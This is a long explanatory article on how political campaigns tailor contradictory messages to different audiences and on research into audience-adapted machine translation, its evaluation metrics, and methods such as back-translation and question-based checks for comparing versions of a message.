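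Other findings involved targeted messages but no evidence of conflicting ones. ZDF reported, for example, that a Left Party politician had aimed ads casting doubt on Western coronavirus vaccines at people interested in the Russian channel RT. The politician chose a message for a receptive audience, but nobody showed that other voters had been told the opposite.

In December 2021 the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, asked the roughly 4,000 people who still had the extension to share their data, because it needed a "perfect case" that it could prove (noyb, 2021). In March 2023 it took the data to regulators, filing complaints against six parties: the center-right CDU, the center-left SPD, the Greens, the Left, the far-right AfD and the small Ecological Democratic Party.

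In the complaints, noyb argued that the parties had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives political opinions special protection, because Facebook chose the ads' recipients by evaluating their political views. That argument would apply even if a party had sent every recipient the same ad. noyb also warned that microtargeting, the practice of sending different political messages to narrow groups, lets a party gain by making contradictory promises. In 2025 it wrote that "some political parties" had run ads with opposing messages in 2021, but it neither named the parties nor quoted the ads.

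The regulators still had not decided any of the cases on the eve of the next federal election, in February 2025. By then some parties had switched to what noyb calls proxy targeting. For instance, a party could select fans of bands that are popular on the right instead of selecting people for right-wing views.

In decisions dated September 24, 2026, five years to the day after the broadcast, Berlin's data protection authority ruled against the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left, according to Rijo's *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* (2026). The four parties received reprimands, which carry no fine, and the AfD's case was still open in October, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Behörde* (2026) reported. The FDP, whose ads had contradicted each other, was not one of the four. noyb had not filed a complaint against it, although the Berlin authority had opened its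 own investigation in 2023.

### Two portraits of Kamala Harris

In the United States, anyone can search Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of Facebook and Instagram ads, to see roughly who saw a political ad. *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting* (Davis, 2025), a University of Chicago undergraduate thesis, describes two ads that the same sponsor, the Future Coalition PAC, ran during the 2024 presidential campaign.

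A group that Davis describes as aligned with the Republicans ran two conflicting ads about Kamala Harris. One thanked her and her husband "for always standing with Israel". It ran only in Michigan from September 23 to 30, almost entirely to people aged 18 to 34, and appeared on screens at least 125,000 times. The other said that Harris was "secretly campaigning on her pro-Palestine beliefs". It ran almost entirely in Pennsylvania from September 18 to 30 and appeared more than a million times. Among the swing states, Michigan has the most Arab American voters and Pennsylvania has the highest proportion of Jewish voters. Davis concludes that the group was trying to turn each audience against Harris, even though its official filings described its digital ads as supporting her.

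This is the clearest contradiction of the three cases. The group ran both ads at once for eight days, so a change of mind can't explain the difference, and its plan would have suffered if voters in the two states had compared the ads. The word "secretly" reduced that risk somewhat, because a Pennsylvanian who heard Harris support Israel could take that as part of the pretense. The group made both statements, and Harris had made neither. The ads call the group's honesty into question, but they harmed voters' understanding of Harris.

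Davis attributes the tactic to Meta's detailed data on users' political leanings. But separating the audiences for these two ads would have required much less data, since a state and an age range were enough.

In the thesis, Davis also analyzed more than 120,000 ads from the Trump and Harris campaigns and outside groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each caption by theme, emotional tone and the candidate it supported or attacked. Davis then compared the labels with the age, gender and state of the people who saw the ads, and all three kinds of label varied significantly with the audience.

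Honest campaigns would likely produce such variation too. A candidate who talks to 20-year-olds about student debt and to 70-year-olds about Medicare will produce a strong statistical pattern without contradicting themselves. With so many ads, even small differences can be statistically significant. Davis's labels cover only the captions, so they would miss a claim made in a picture or video. The archive records who saw an ad, which depends on Meta's algorithms as well as the sponsor's choices. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) is about this complication.

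Finding contradictions would require comparing the ads' claims. A collection of 120,000 ads contains about 7.2 billion possible pairs. Only pairs from the same sponsor could show a sponsor contradicting itself, but even those would be far too many for one student to read.

### Dubbed politicians and avatars

None of these cases depended on AI to write or translate a message. Campaigns have since used AI for both. In the public examples so far, the messages were tailored to each audience but did not contradict one another.

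In 2020 a party leader in an Indian state election used deepfake technology to appear in videos speaking several local languages. *Pushing Voters' Buttons*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the videos as delivering "the same message", which suggests that the campaign changed the language and the speaker's apparent fluency but not the content. Only a comparison of transcripts could rule out smaller changes, such as an omitted condition, but the article's short description gives no reason to call the videos contradictory. They are better evidence that a campaign could make such versions than that it misused them.

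The videos may still have misled people about the speaker. In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, sent residents recorded calls in which an AI copy of his voice spoke languages he doesn't know, including Mandarin and Yiddish. Adams said people had stopped him in the street to say they hadn't realized he spoke Mandarin. The calls could be accurate about city services and still leave people believing he spoke their language. That might matter to a voter, since learning a community's language takes effort and suggests a real connection with the people who speak it. Stating at the start of the call that software had translated it would have prevented the mistake.

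Both major candidates in South Korea's 2022 presidential election used AI-generated avatars to connect with voters, according to the same DeepLearning.AI article. With an avatar, a campaign can change the candidate's manner for each audience and produce more footage than the candidate could record. The article doesn't report either avatar making a promise that conflicted with the candidate's own.

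Companies that sell synthetic voices have concentrated on impersonation. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a filter designed to stop users from cloning the voices of political candidates and public officials, along with watermarks and a free tool for detecting the company's audio. These measures help when a stranger impersonates a candidate, but they do much less when the candidate's own staff write one text for Spanish speakers and another for English speakers, because neither recording would be an impersonation.

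### Text bots in the 2026 US campaign

Text-message bots that spoke for candidates before the 2026 midterm elections wrote a new reply for each voter, so reporters had no single message to save and translate, as they would with a dubbed video.

NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that a person at the campaign usually wrote and sent the first text, and an AI bot took over once the voter answered. Convos, which sells such bots, promised replies within 30 seconds in any language. Its chief executive said it had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was about halfway to a target of more than 100. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held more than 20,000 conversations, some lasting hours.

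The bots also recorded what voters said they wanted, and campaigns used the answers to shape later messages. A campaign could therefore learn what a voter hoped to hear and tailor the reply to it within a single private conversation.

NPR reported no case of a bot making incompatible promises to two voters, but it could happen. Suppose a bot is replying for the mayoral candidate whose city plans a $5 driving charge. If a driver asks whether the charge will ever rise, and the bot answers "no" because that seems helpful, it has made a promise the candidate never approved.

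Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the earlier cases. The Future Coalition PAC chose both of its messages. With a bot, the campaign supplies the candidate's positions, the vendor sets up the system and the model writes the replies, so a voter can receive a false promise that nobody intended. The campaign could still read the conversations afterwards and correct any mistakes.

Some people in the texting industry share the concern. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, told NPR that the danger of false information outweighed the benefits, and that people could lead a bot into saying horrific things in a candidate's voice. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, said that campaigns should immediately tell voters when they are talking to a persuasive bot. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in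 the first message. A voter who knows they are talking to a bot can treat its answers with caution, but still can't see what it told anyone else.

Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the bots contradicted themselves. Vendors told NPR that their clients don't want publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. The lack of a documented contradiction is therefore weak evidence that the bots were consistent.

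### How common the practice is

The known cases prove that campaigns sometimes tell groups conflicting things, but they can't show how often this happens. Estimating a rate would require a fair sample of campaigns and all the messages each one sent. The known cases are only those that somebody was able to find and thought worth publishing. Reporters have little reason to write about a party that tells everybody the same thing, which makes contradictions look more common than they are. But conflicting promises in private texts or closed meetings may never come out, which has the opposite effect.

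German research from 2021 suggests that parties mostly repeated the same messages. Universität Mainz's *3. Weekly Analyse der Posts & Ads zur Bundestagswahl 21* (2021), which tracked the campaign's ads, found that the Greens, the SPD and the CDU produced new ads in different versions but kept to a few central messages for selected groups. In a study published by Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, a state media regulator, ads aimed only at women or only at young people made up a modest part of the total. Both studies found that the FDP ran an unusually large number of ads, and running more versions gives an advertiser more chances to contradict itself.

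Larger studies tend to measure targeting but not content. Hase and Knöpfle (2025), in *Personalisierte Politik*, summarize an analysis by Fabio Votta and colleagues of 2.5 million social media ads in 95 countries from 2020 to 2022. Microtargeting was most common in places such as the United States, Canada and Germany, and parties of the left and right used it equally. But the study recorded how advertisers chose their audiences and did not examine the ads' content, so a party could count as a heavy user of microtargeting even if it sent every group the same message.

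Such studies are also limited by their archives. Votta, who runs a public dashboard of political ads, warns that the platforms' ad libraries are sometimes incomplete. Gaps matter more for this question than for most, because a contradiction between two ads can't be seen if either one is missing.

### The EU's rules and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Union has tried to make targeting rarer and easier to see through its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025. According to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI), advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected it from the people concerned and those people explicitly agreed to this use. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or health.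 There are exceptions for messages that parties and nonprofit groups send to their members, former members and newsletter subscribers.

Advertisers must also adopt internal rules on targeting, keep records of their targeting and give recipients detailed information. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the authorities. Hase and Knöpfle add that the regulation requires clear labels on political ads, public archives of the ads and documentation of the targeting criteria.

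If these rules had applied in 2021, they would have forbidden selecting people by their political opinions, and the consent requirement would have made it much harder to use favorite bands as a substitute. An archive that listed the targeting criteria could have shown the FDP's two ads and their intended audiences without the help of 17,000 volunteers. But the rules govern data and disclosure, so they don't require a party's ads to agree with one another. A party could still put up contradictory posters in two towns, which takes no personal data.

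Meta and Google responded by barring political ads in the EU from October 2025, a decision Meta blamed on the new rules. Hase and Knöpfle report that researchers criticized the withdrawal because some political advertising will remain on the platforms but will be harder to study. Jörg Haßler, a communication researcher they interviewed, pointed out that people outside the established institutions could get around the ban.

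By September 2026, state election campaigns were under way in Germany without these ads. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, found that the campaigns in eastern Germany seemed to have become more varied rather than poorer. But the platforms' recommendation algorithms had become more important, and he observed that they reward populism. A party can still write one post for drivers and another for climate campaigners, and rely on the algorithm to show each post to its audience. Since neither post is a paid ad, an ad archive may not record who saw them.

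## Experiments on translation tailored to an audience

A reporter can see that a party's English and Spanish speeches differ, but can't tell how adaptation changed the message without an unadapted version to compare. In an experiment, Merx and colleagues produced both versions by having language models translate the same English sentences with and without a note about the audience. They turned off random variation in the models' output, so differences between the two translations came from the note.

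### The same sentence with and without a brief

The experiment compares translations made without an added instruction, *t*₀ = *f*(*s*), with translations made with an instruction *c*, *t* = *f*(*s*, *c*). Earlier studies of such instructions typically covered one language pair and three to five passages. In a June 2026 study, Merx and colleagues used 504 sentences from BOUQuET, a test collection that includes conversation, social media posts, stories and how-to guides. The models translated them into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. French and Ukrainian speakers show politeness largely through their choice of pronoun, while Khmer and Javanese have more elaborate systems of polite and familiar speech. The instructions were the same for all five languages.

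An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100. The translation rating measures how well the translation preserves the meaning, and adaptedness measures how well it fits the instruction. The translation rating uses error span annotation, in which a rater marks each faulty stretch of text as a minor error, such as awkward phrasing, or a major one, such as an omission, and then gives an overall score. To check the judge, one native speaker of each language scored 160 translations in the same way.

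The native speakers' scores for meaning and adaptedness usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.86 (the maximum is 1). But the two scores differed by more than 20 points for 12% of the translations, and for 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

That translation was accurate but unpleasant. A pleasant but inaccurate translation is more dangerous for a speaker who makes promises, and the 12% figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

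### Who gained from instructions

The table gives average scores across the five languages, without and with instructions. The number after each Gemma model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Adaptedness | Translation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 → 65.8 | 68.9 → 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2 → 85.4 | 80.5 → 82.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 → 91.7 | 88.1 → 90.1 |
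| Gemma 4 31B | 87.2 → 97.4 | 94.1 → 97.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 → 95.7 | 93.6 → 97.3 |

All but the smallest model produced much better-adapted translations when given an instruction. For the 12B model, an instruction raised adaptedness by 11.1 points, while showing it five similar sentences with their translations raised adaptedness by only 2.9 points. Showing it the surrounding paragraph lowered adaptedness by 2.5 points.

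The table's evidence that adaptation also improves accuracy is weak, because the judge could see the instruction while it rated the meaning. When the researchers hid the instruction, the 27B model's gain of 2.4 points in French became a loss of 2.3, and its gain of 1.2 in Khmer became a loss of 3.4. A judge that can't see the instruction may penalize a translation for a tone the speaker wanted, while one that can see it may excuse a change of meaning because it suits the tone. Merx and colleagues have no human ratings made without the instruction, so they can't say which judge is more accurate. They treat the result as a limit on their claim about accuracy, but it doesn't undermine their claim about adaptedness.

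The gains also depended on the kind of text. For the 27B model, instructions raised adaptedness by 16.5 points in conversation and 14.8 in social media comments, but by only 2.5 in how-to guides. In a second test collection, news gained almost nothing, while speech gained 12 to 16 points. Models tend to write in a formal style by default, which already suits news and how-to guides. Someone translating a safety notice therefore gains little by asking for a friendlier tone, and the translation could lose a warning. Speeches are harder because they benefit from adaptation but also contain many promises.

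One instruction can rightly produce different results in different languages. In a separate test of formality, Merx and colleagues described a public forum where two people had just met, without saying whether the translation should be formal. The 27B model used formal language in about 90% of the Hindi translations that the test could score and 7% of the German ones. The researchers explain that Germans usually address strangers online informally, while Hindi marks respect for strangers in its grammar. An auditor comparing the two versions would find a large difference in politeness that needs no correction.

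### When the small model lost the language

The 4B model often failed to produce a usable translation when given an instruction. Its rate of critical failures rose from 7.0% to 45.5% in Javanese and from 2.6% to 16.5% in Ukrainian. Most of these outputs were in the wrong language, such as Indonesian instead of Javanese, or answered a question instead of translating it. The 12B and 27B models failed less than 0.6% of the time.

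Merx and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the small model on the 27B model's translations, which cut the failure rate to 4.0% in Javanese and to zero in Ukrainian. But small models appeal to anyone who wants to translate cheaply or on a phone, and many of their users couldn't tell Javanese from Indonesian.

### Briefs that models write for themselves

Few users will write an instruction for every sentence, so Merx and colleagues also had the two largest Gemma models write their own instructions from the surrounding paragraph. With its own instructions, Gemma 4 31B achieved 80% of the adaptedness gain it got from the human-revised ones, and Gemma 3 27B achieved 71%.

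Putting the same paragraph directly in the prompt had lowered the 27B model's adaptedness by 2.3 points, but turning it into a brief raised adaptedness by 6.5 points. The researchers concluded from Gemma 4's written reasoning that models tend to draft a translation immediately and then focus on single words, without considering who will read it. Writing a brief makes them consider the reader first.

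A brief can also lose facts. In another of their tests, the translation has to use the right grammatical gender for a person, but only the preceding sentence reveals whether that person is a man or a woman. Gemma 3 27B got the gender right 47% of the time from the sentence alone, 67.5% with the preceding text, 60.7% with its own brief, and 72.9% with an instruction that stated the gender. The model's own briefs improved the tone of its translations but left out some of the information in the text. If a speaker makes a promise in one sentence and limits it in the sentence before, a brief about tone could leave out the limit.

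### Is "finalement" faithful?

The Gemma model turned "I am glad that you agree" into "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". Most of its changes were easy to defend. "Super", for example, avoids the clumsy "content(e)" of the first attempt, which left the speaker's gender open. "Finalement" is harder to defend because it adds a claim about something that happened earlier.

The word is arguably faithful to the speaker's intent, and a human translator might well have chosen it too. An English speaker could make those six words sarcastic through tone of voice alone, but a written translation has to convey sarcasm through its wording. Someone who is sarcastically "glad" that a friend agrees is often complaining that it took so long.

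However, the model had only the sentence and the instruction, and neither mentioned an earlier disagreement. The speaker might have been mocking a friend who agrees with everybody, or one who hadn't really agreed at all. The model picked one explanation and added it to the speaker's words, which was unnecessary because "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord" is already casual and can easily be read as sarcastic.

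"Finalement" therefore matches the speaker's tone but adds something the speaker didn't say. If the earlier messages show the friend objecting, the addition is true and probably welcome. Otherwise, the model has made up an argument between two friends. That does little harm in a chat, where the friend can ask what the speaker meant, but similar additions can do more harm at work.

### Emails to a Japanese supervisor

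Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, studied five fictional emails that American employees of a large technology company wrote as if to a supervisor. The emails asked for a deadline extension, declined an after-hours event, disagreed with a timeline, apologized for sending the wrong data, and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese three times, each time with a different prompt.

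The shortest prompt contained only a request for a translation. The audience prompt specified that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and that the tone should be polite and respectful. The etiquette prompt also described Japanese business customs, including forms of address, standard opening phrases, and the way junior staff show humility and apologize more often.

The researchers found that the emails became steadily more Japanese in several respects as the prompts grew longer. With the shortest prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a polite suffix such as *-san*. It switched to the surname with the audience prompt and added the supervisor's job title with the etiquette prompt. Apologies and thanks also became more intense. The emails' directness hardly changed, although the researchers had expected it to decrease.

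Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated all 15 translations on seven-point scales, without seeing the English.

| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts clearly improved the tone. Only the etiquette prompt clearly increased willingness to comply, by 0.23 points, and its small lead over the audience prompt could be due to chance. The effects on what people said they would do were modest, and the experiment used five emails and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. One email only said thank you, so it isn't clear what complying with it would mean.

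Even so, the result suggests that adaptation can change how readers act as well as how they feel about a message. That isn't necessarily manipulation. If a literal translation makes a polite American request sound rude, the supervisor is less likely to agree, and a better translation should undo that damage. The etiquette prompt may have only restored the effect of the English, or it may have made the request more persuasive than the original. The study can't show which, because nobody measured how American supervisors responded to the English emails.

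The etiquette prompt also changed the content of one email. In English, the employee asks for two more days because a dashboard is out of date, and says the colleague who runs it has promised an update within 24 hours. The employee apologizes for any inconvenience but doesn't admit causing the delay. The Japanese version adds a phrase that means "my failure to check properly".

Tenzer and colleagues classify this phrase as self-deprecation, which Japanese speakers use to soften a request. A Japanese supervisor may well read it as a formality, but it is also an admission of fault. If the company later loses a client over the delay, the supervisor will have a written admission that the employee never made in English. An American manager reading the original would blame the dashboard, while the Japanese supervisor could reasonably blame the employee. The prompt was a general instruction to be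 humble, and the model added the specific fault. Under Nord's loyalty principle, someone would have to show the employee the added admission before the email went out.

Because the tone and the content changed together, we can't tell from the ratings whether readers responded to the politer tone or to the admission. Another experiment could test a version that kept the honorifics but left out "my failure to check properly". If readers liked it just as much, the model could drop the admission without making the message less popular. If they liked it less, the employee would have to choose between getting the extension and keeping a clean record.

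### What benchmarks count as fidelity

Researchers who build tests of culture-aware translation disagree about what a faithful translation must preserve. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines fidelity as keeping the literal meaning and content. Its test uses sentences from classic novels in 12 language directions and scores fidelity separately from naturalness, cultural adaptation and two other qualities. By this definition, both "finalement" and the employee's admission would probably lose points.

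Yuan and colleagues found a trade-off between fidelity and naturalness. When they asked models to write naturally for the target readers, naturalness rose in 11 of 12 model setups but fidelity fell in 10. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 0.33 points for naturalness and lost 0.16 for fidelity on a seven-point scale. The losses were mostly small, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models improved slightly on both, so adaptation doesn't have to reduce fidelity. But asking only for a natural translation will probably lose a little of the content.

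*From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts errors into seven types. Its test contains 7,959 Chinese sentences with idioms, slang and other expressions that depend on cultural knowledge. One error type, over-interpretation, is adding explanations, background or value judgments that aren't in the source, which is close to what happened with "finalement". Another, pragmatic shift, is changing the politeness or the apparent relationship between the speakers. Applied strictly, this category would penalize replacing a supervisor's first name with a job title, even though Japanese readers preferred the emails that did so.

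In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), 75 ordinary readers, native speakers of 15 languages, rated marketing emails translated by seven models, scoring content and audience separately from 0 to 3. The average was 2.02 for suiting the audience and 1.79 for keeping the content, and all seven models scored higher on audience. Readers can evidently find an email suitable even when it has lost some of its message. Puns scored lowest, at 1.45. For example, models often translated a cheese shop's Valentine's Day line, "Will you brie mine?", as "be my cheese".

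The best model in that study was GPT-5, which is now well behind the leading models. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five Soviet comedies. It focused on 71 lines that Russian speakers had voted their favorites, many of which people still quote as jokes. In one, a kindly kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a menacing rhyme. On its own, Opus 5.5 translated the line accurately but without the rhyme. When given a short note on why the line was difficult, it rhymed "gruff" with "stuff".

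Human evaluators found that, with such notes, GPT-6 Sol's translations of these lines came close to the approved ones on most of the films. The notes helped most when a person had checked them, and the models' own analyses were less useful. Yuan and colleagues had found a different weakness in older models, which could pick the right translation of a term in a multiple-choice question but still mistranslate it in a sentence. The newest models use explanations well but don't always identify what needs explaining. If a model misses the second meaning of a coded appeal, it may translate only the innocent one.

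### How automatic scores work

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic scores. ChrF++ compares a translation with a human reference translation by counting the short runs of characters, words and word pairs they share. It calculates precision (*P*), the share of the translation that matches the reference, and recall (*R*), the share of the reference that appears in the translation. With the usual setting, it combines them as 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight.

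A simplified calculation that counts only single words shows the weakness of this approach. Suppose the reference is "We will keep the plant open until 2030 if orders hold up." A translation that stops after "2030" omits the condition, but all eight of its words appear in the 12-word reference, so *P* is 1, *R* is 0.67 and the score is 0.71. A more conversational translation, "The plant's staying open till 2030, as long as the orders keep coming", keeps the condition but scores only 0.41 because it shares just five words with the reference.

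Researchers built COMET to evaluate translations without relying on exact word matches. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) explains that it uses a multilingual language model that developers trained further to estimate a translation's quality. The model converts the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and predicts the score a person would give. A variant called CometKiwi works without a reference translation, and another, XCOMET, also marks the errors it detects.

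An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with a scoring guide in its prompt. Merx and colleagues' judge received the instruction, the source sentence and the translation, and returned a list of errors, a warning if the output wasn't a translation, the two scores and a short comment. Unlike ChrF++ and COMET, an LLM judge can take the audience into account, but it may fail to detect the kinds of errors the translation model makes. In the main experiment, Google models drafted the instructions, wrote the translations and judged them, although the main results also held for translations by Qwen3.5.

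The three methods scored adapted translations very differently. Instructions raised the judge's scores for the 27B model, but lowered XCOMET by 0.014 to 0.049 on its scale from 0 to 1 and ChrF++ by 3.7 to 11.1 points out of 100. In conversation and social media, the judge rated the adapted translation higher while COMET rated the plain one higher in 21% to 50% of cases, partly because the reference translations were rather formal. Choosing a system by its COMET score would therefore favor plain translations over adapted ones.

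COMET can also miss a complete failure. When the 4B model began to write Indonesian instead of Javanese, its XCOMET score for Javanese rose from 0.625 to 0.707.

### How well the scores agree with people

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, found that XCOMET even scored translations of Chinese social media posts higher when they had severe errors. In a set of 1,444 translations, those with severe errors averaged 0.743 out of 1, and those with none averaged 0.568. In one example, a user literally asks how many "meters" of something a person bought, but "meters" is slang for money, so the question is about the price. XCOMET gave the nonsensical literal translation 0.88. Qiu and colleagues attribute the higher scores for bad translations to literal translations, which stay close to the source's words but miss what people mean by them.

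COMET does much better on some other material. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of four Indian languages, its scores closely matched those of native speakers overall. The match was weakest for hints and for words like "here" and "that", whose meaning depends on the situation. COMET is therefore better at detecting large, obvious errors than changed implications, such as the one in "finalement".

In the table below, 1 means perfect agreement with people and 0 means none. The studies used different statistics, so figures can be compared only within a row.

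| Study | COMET or XCOMET | ChrF++ | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merx and colleagues, meaning | 0.27–0.62 | 0.35–0.51 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Merx and colleagues, adaptedness | – | – | 0.54–0.82 |
| Han and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.07 or less | – | 0.34 (GPT-5.5), 0.44 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *VakyArth* | 0.86 | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | – | – | 0.39–0.47 |

LLM judges did better than the older scores in every study that compared them, but they were far from perfect. They were less reliable in judging how well a version suited its audience than in judging its meaning. Merx and colleagues' judge agreed with people less on adaptedness than on meaning in every language. In *TransMeme* (2026), which tested adapting memes for other cultures, the judge agreed with people most on whether a version kept the original's intent and least on cultural adaptation.

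Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. In Yuan and colleagues' study, two professional annotators agreed with each other about as much as the judge agreed with them, at 0.42 to 0.49. Merx and colleagues had only one annotator per language, so their figures measure how closely the judge matched that person's taste.

Judges agree more closely with people when they are told what to look for. Han and colleagues' judge reads a short human-written explanation of the key expression, and in a test on one model's translations, removing the explanation cut its agreement with people from 0.88 to 0.62. Qiu and colleagues found that brief cultural hints raised a small model's rate of exact agreement with human scores from 32% to 44%. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that an LLM judge that scored a whole film's subtitles didn't track people's opinions of the most important lines, while one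 that checked those lines individually did. Similarly, leaving out "if orders hold up" could have little effect on the average score of a long speech.

Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, recommend writing down a translation's requirements at the start, using them to instruct the model and review the result, and having a person make the final corrections. The company with the plant could list its condition among those requirements. The model would then be told to keep the words, and the reviewer to look for them.

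### One version at a time

These studies use ChrF++, COMET and LLM judges to score each translation against its source, a reference or an instruction, but never against what another audience received. Accurate translations of the mayoral candidate's opposite promises about the $5 charge could therefore each score 100.

Translations of the same message can also differ in meaning without scoring low. If the candidate's vague promise to do "what is right for the city" after a year implies an end to the charge in Spanish and a higher charge in Polish, a judge that saw only one version might find no serious error. The change in meaning could even raise the adaptedness scores if the model was instructed to reassure drivers in Spanish and campaigners in Polish. To find the conflict, someone would have to compare the two versions directly or check what each implies will happen to the charge after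 a year.

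## Checking the versions of a message against one another

A direct comparison of versions starts with a list of what the speaker committed to. Suppose the candidate who discussed the $5 driving charge becomes mayor and issues a statement with five commitments. An AI system translates it into Spanish for commuters, Polish for retirees and Vietnamese for shopkeepers, and the mayor reads none of these languages. The table gives the changed passages in English.

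| The mayor's words | Spanish | Polish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The charge will stay at $5 until the end of 2028." | Kept | Weakened: "We hope to keep the charge at $5 until the end of 2028." | Kept |
| "Drivers with disabled parking permits will not pay." | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "If the state approves our grant, 40 new buses will be running by June." | Strengthened: "40 new buses will be running by June." | Kept | Kept |
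| "We will bill drivers biweekly." | Kept: "twice a week" | Kept: "every two weeks" | Kept: "every two weeks" |
| "Delivery vans will not be exempt." | Kept | Dropped | Reversed: "Delivery vans will be exempt." |
| Share kept | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Two of the three pairs of versions conflict. The Spanish version disagrees with the Polish one about billing, and with the Vietnamese one about billing and vans. The Polish and Vietnamese versions don't conflict, although together they contain three of the four errors. The Polish version never mentions vans, so it doesn't contradict the Vietnamese version's false promise to shopkeepers. The weakened price promise and the missing grant condition don't cause a conflict either, because the city could satisfy everyone by holding the price and running the buses, though commuters could still be misled about how certain the buses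 are.

If a translator corrects all four errors, each version includes all five commitments correctly, but the Spanish one still conflicts with the other two. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, and each translation uses one of these legitimate meanings, so the mayor has to fix the English. Someone who compared each version only with the English would find nothing wrong.

The share kept also counts every commitment equally. The reversed promise would cost a shopkeeper with three vans $75 in a five-day week, while a misunderstanding about billing might cost nothing. The list of changes is therefore more useful than the percentage.

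### Translating back into English

The mayor could fill in this table without knowing the three languages by using back-translation. A second system translates each version into English, and the mayor compares each translation with the original statement.

Checking versions against one another helps, within limits. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbor. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would have scored about 50%. People who saw the Spanish translated back into English were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish.

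The second translation can also hide a mistake in the first by correcting it. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, recalls an early study in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. The mayor could have the same problem with billing, since the Polish for "every two weeks" might well come back as "biweekly".

Oksanen measured how training affects such repairs, using farm machinery manuals in English and 24 other languages. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in the translations, such as a wrong number or a missing "not", and had a small language model translate the altered text back into English. The errors were still visible in 81% of the results, but in only 65% after the model was trained on the manufacturer's other manuals. When "must" had been weakened to "should" or "may", the share fell from 94% to 30%. In one altered Estonian sentence, operators "should" dispose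 of used oil, but the trained model translated this as "must".

In 40% of the training pairs whose English contained a word like "must", the other language had no direct equivalent, often because it used an imperative instead. The model apparently learned to put "must" in English instructions whether or not the other language had an equivalent, even as its COMET score for translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A city that trained a back-translator on its own announcements could likewise end up with a tool that returns what the city usually says, regardless of the text it is given.

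Scoring the round trip automatically doesn't solve the problem, because *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that such scores depend more on how predictable a text is than on how well the first system translated it. The scores did expose translations in the wrong Indian script, which the automatic metric CometKiwi rated normally. So back-translation is good at catching a complete failure, but a familiar-sounding promise may pass even if its meaning has changed.

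### Asking every version the same questions

A reader comparing two long English texts can easily miss a small difference, and questions direct attention to particular facts. In *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model first lists the facts in the source message, and a second model discards any that the source doesn't support. A third model writes questions about the source, usually about three per sentence. It answers them once from the source and once from a back-translation of the translated version. The score is the average similarity between the two answers to each question.

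AskQE compares each translation with its source, but an auditor could answer the same questions from each version of a message and compare the answers across versions.

| Question | Source | Spanish | Polish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the city bill drivers? | Biweekly | Twice a week | Every two weeks | Every two weeks |
| Do the new buses depend on a grant? | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
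| Will delivery vans pay? | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No |

Reading across the rows reveals the conflict over billing, while reading down a column would show how well that version matches the source. The model must be allowed to answer "Not stated", because a forced guess could hide an omission.

AskQE clearly separated serious mistakes from trivial ones when the errors were artificial. The answers' average overlap was 0.815 out of 1 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.496 for those with an altered meaning. The gap was much smaller on real translations of biomedical texts, where the average was 0.736 for translations without significant errors and 0.688 for those with critical ones. Even so, a simulation that accepted or rejected translations by this score agreed with professional annotators 75.75% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the other automatic scores.

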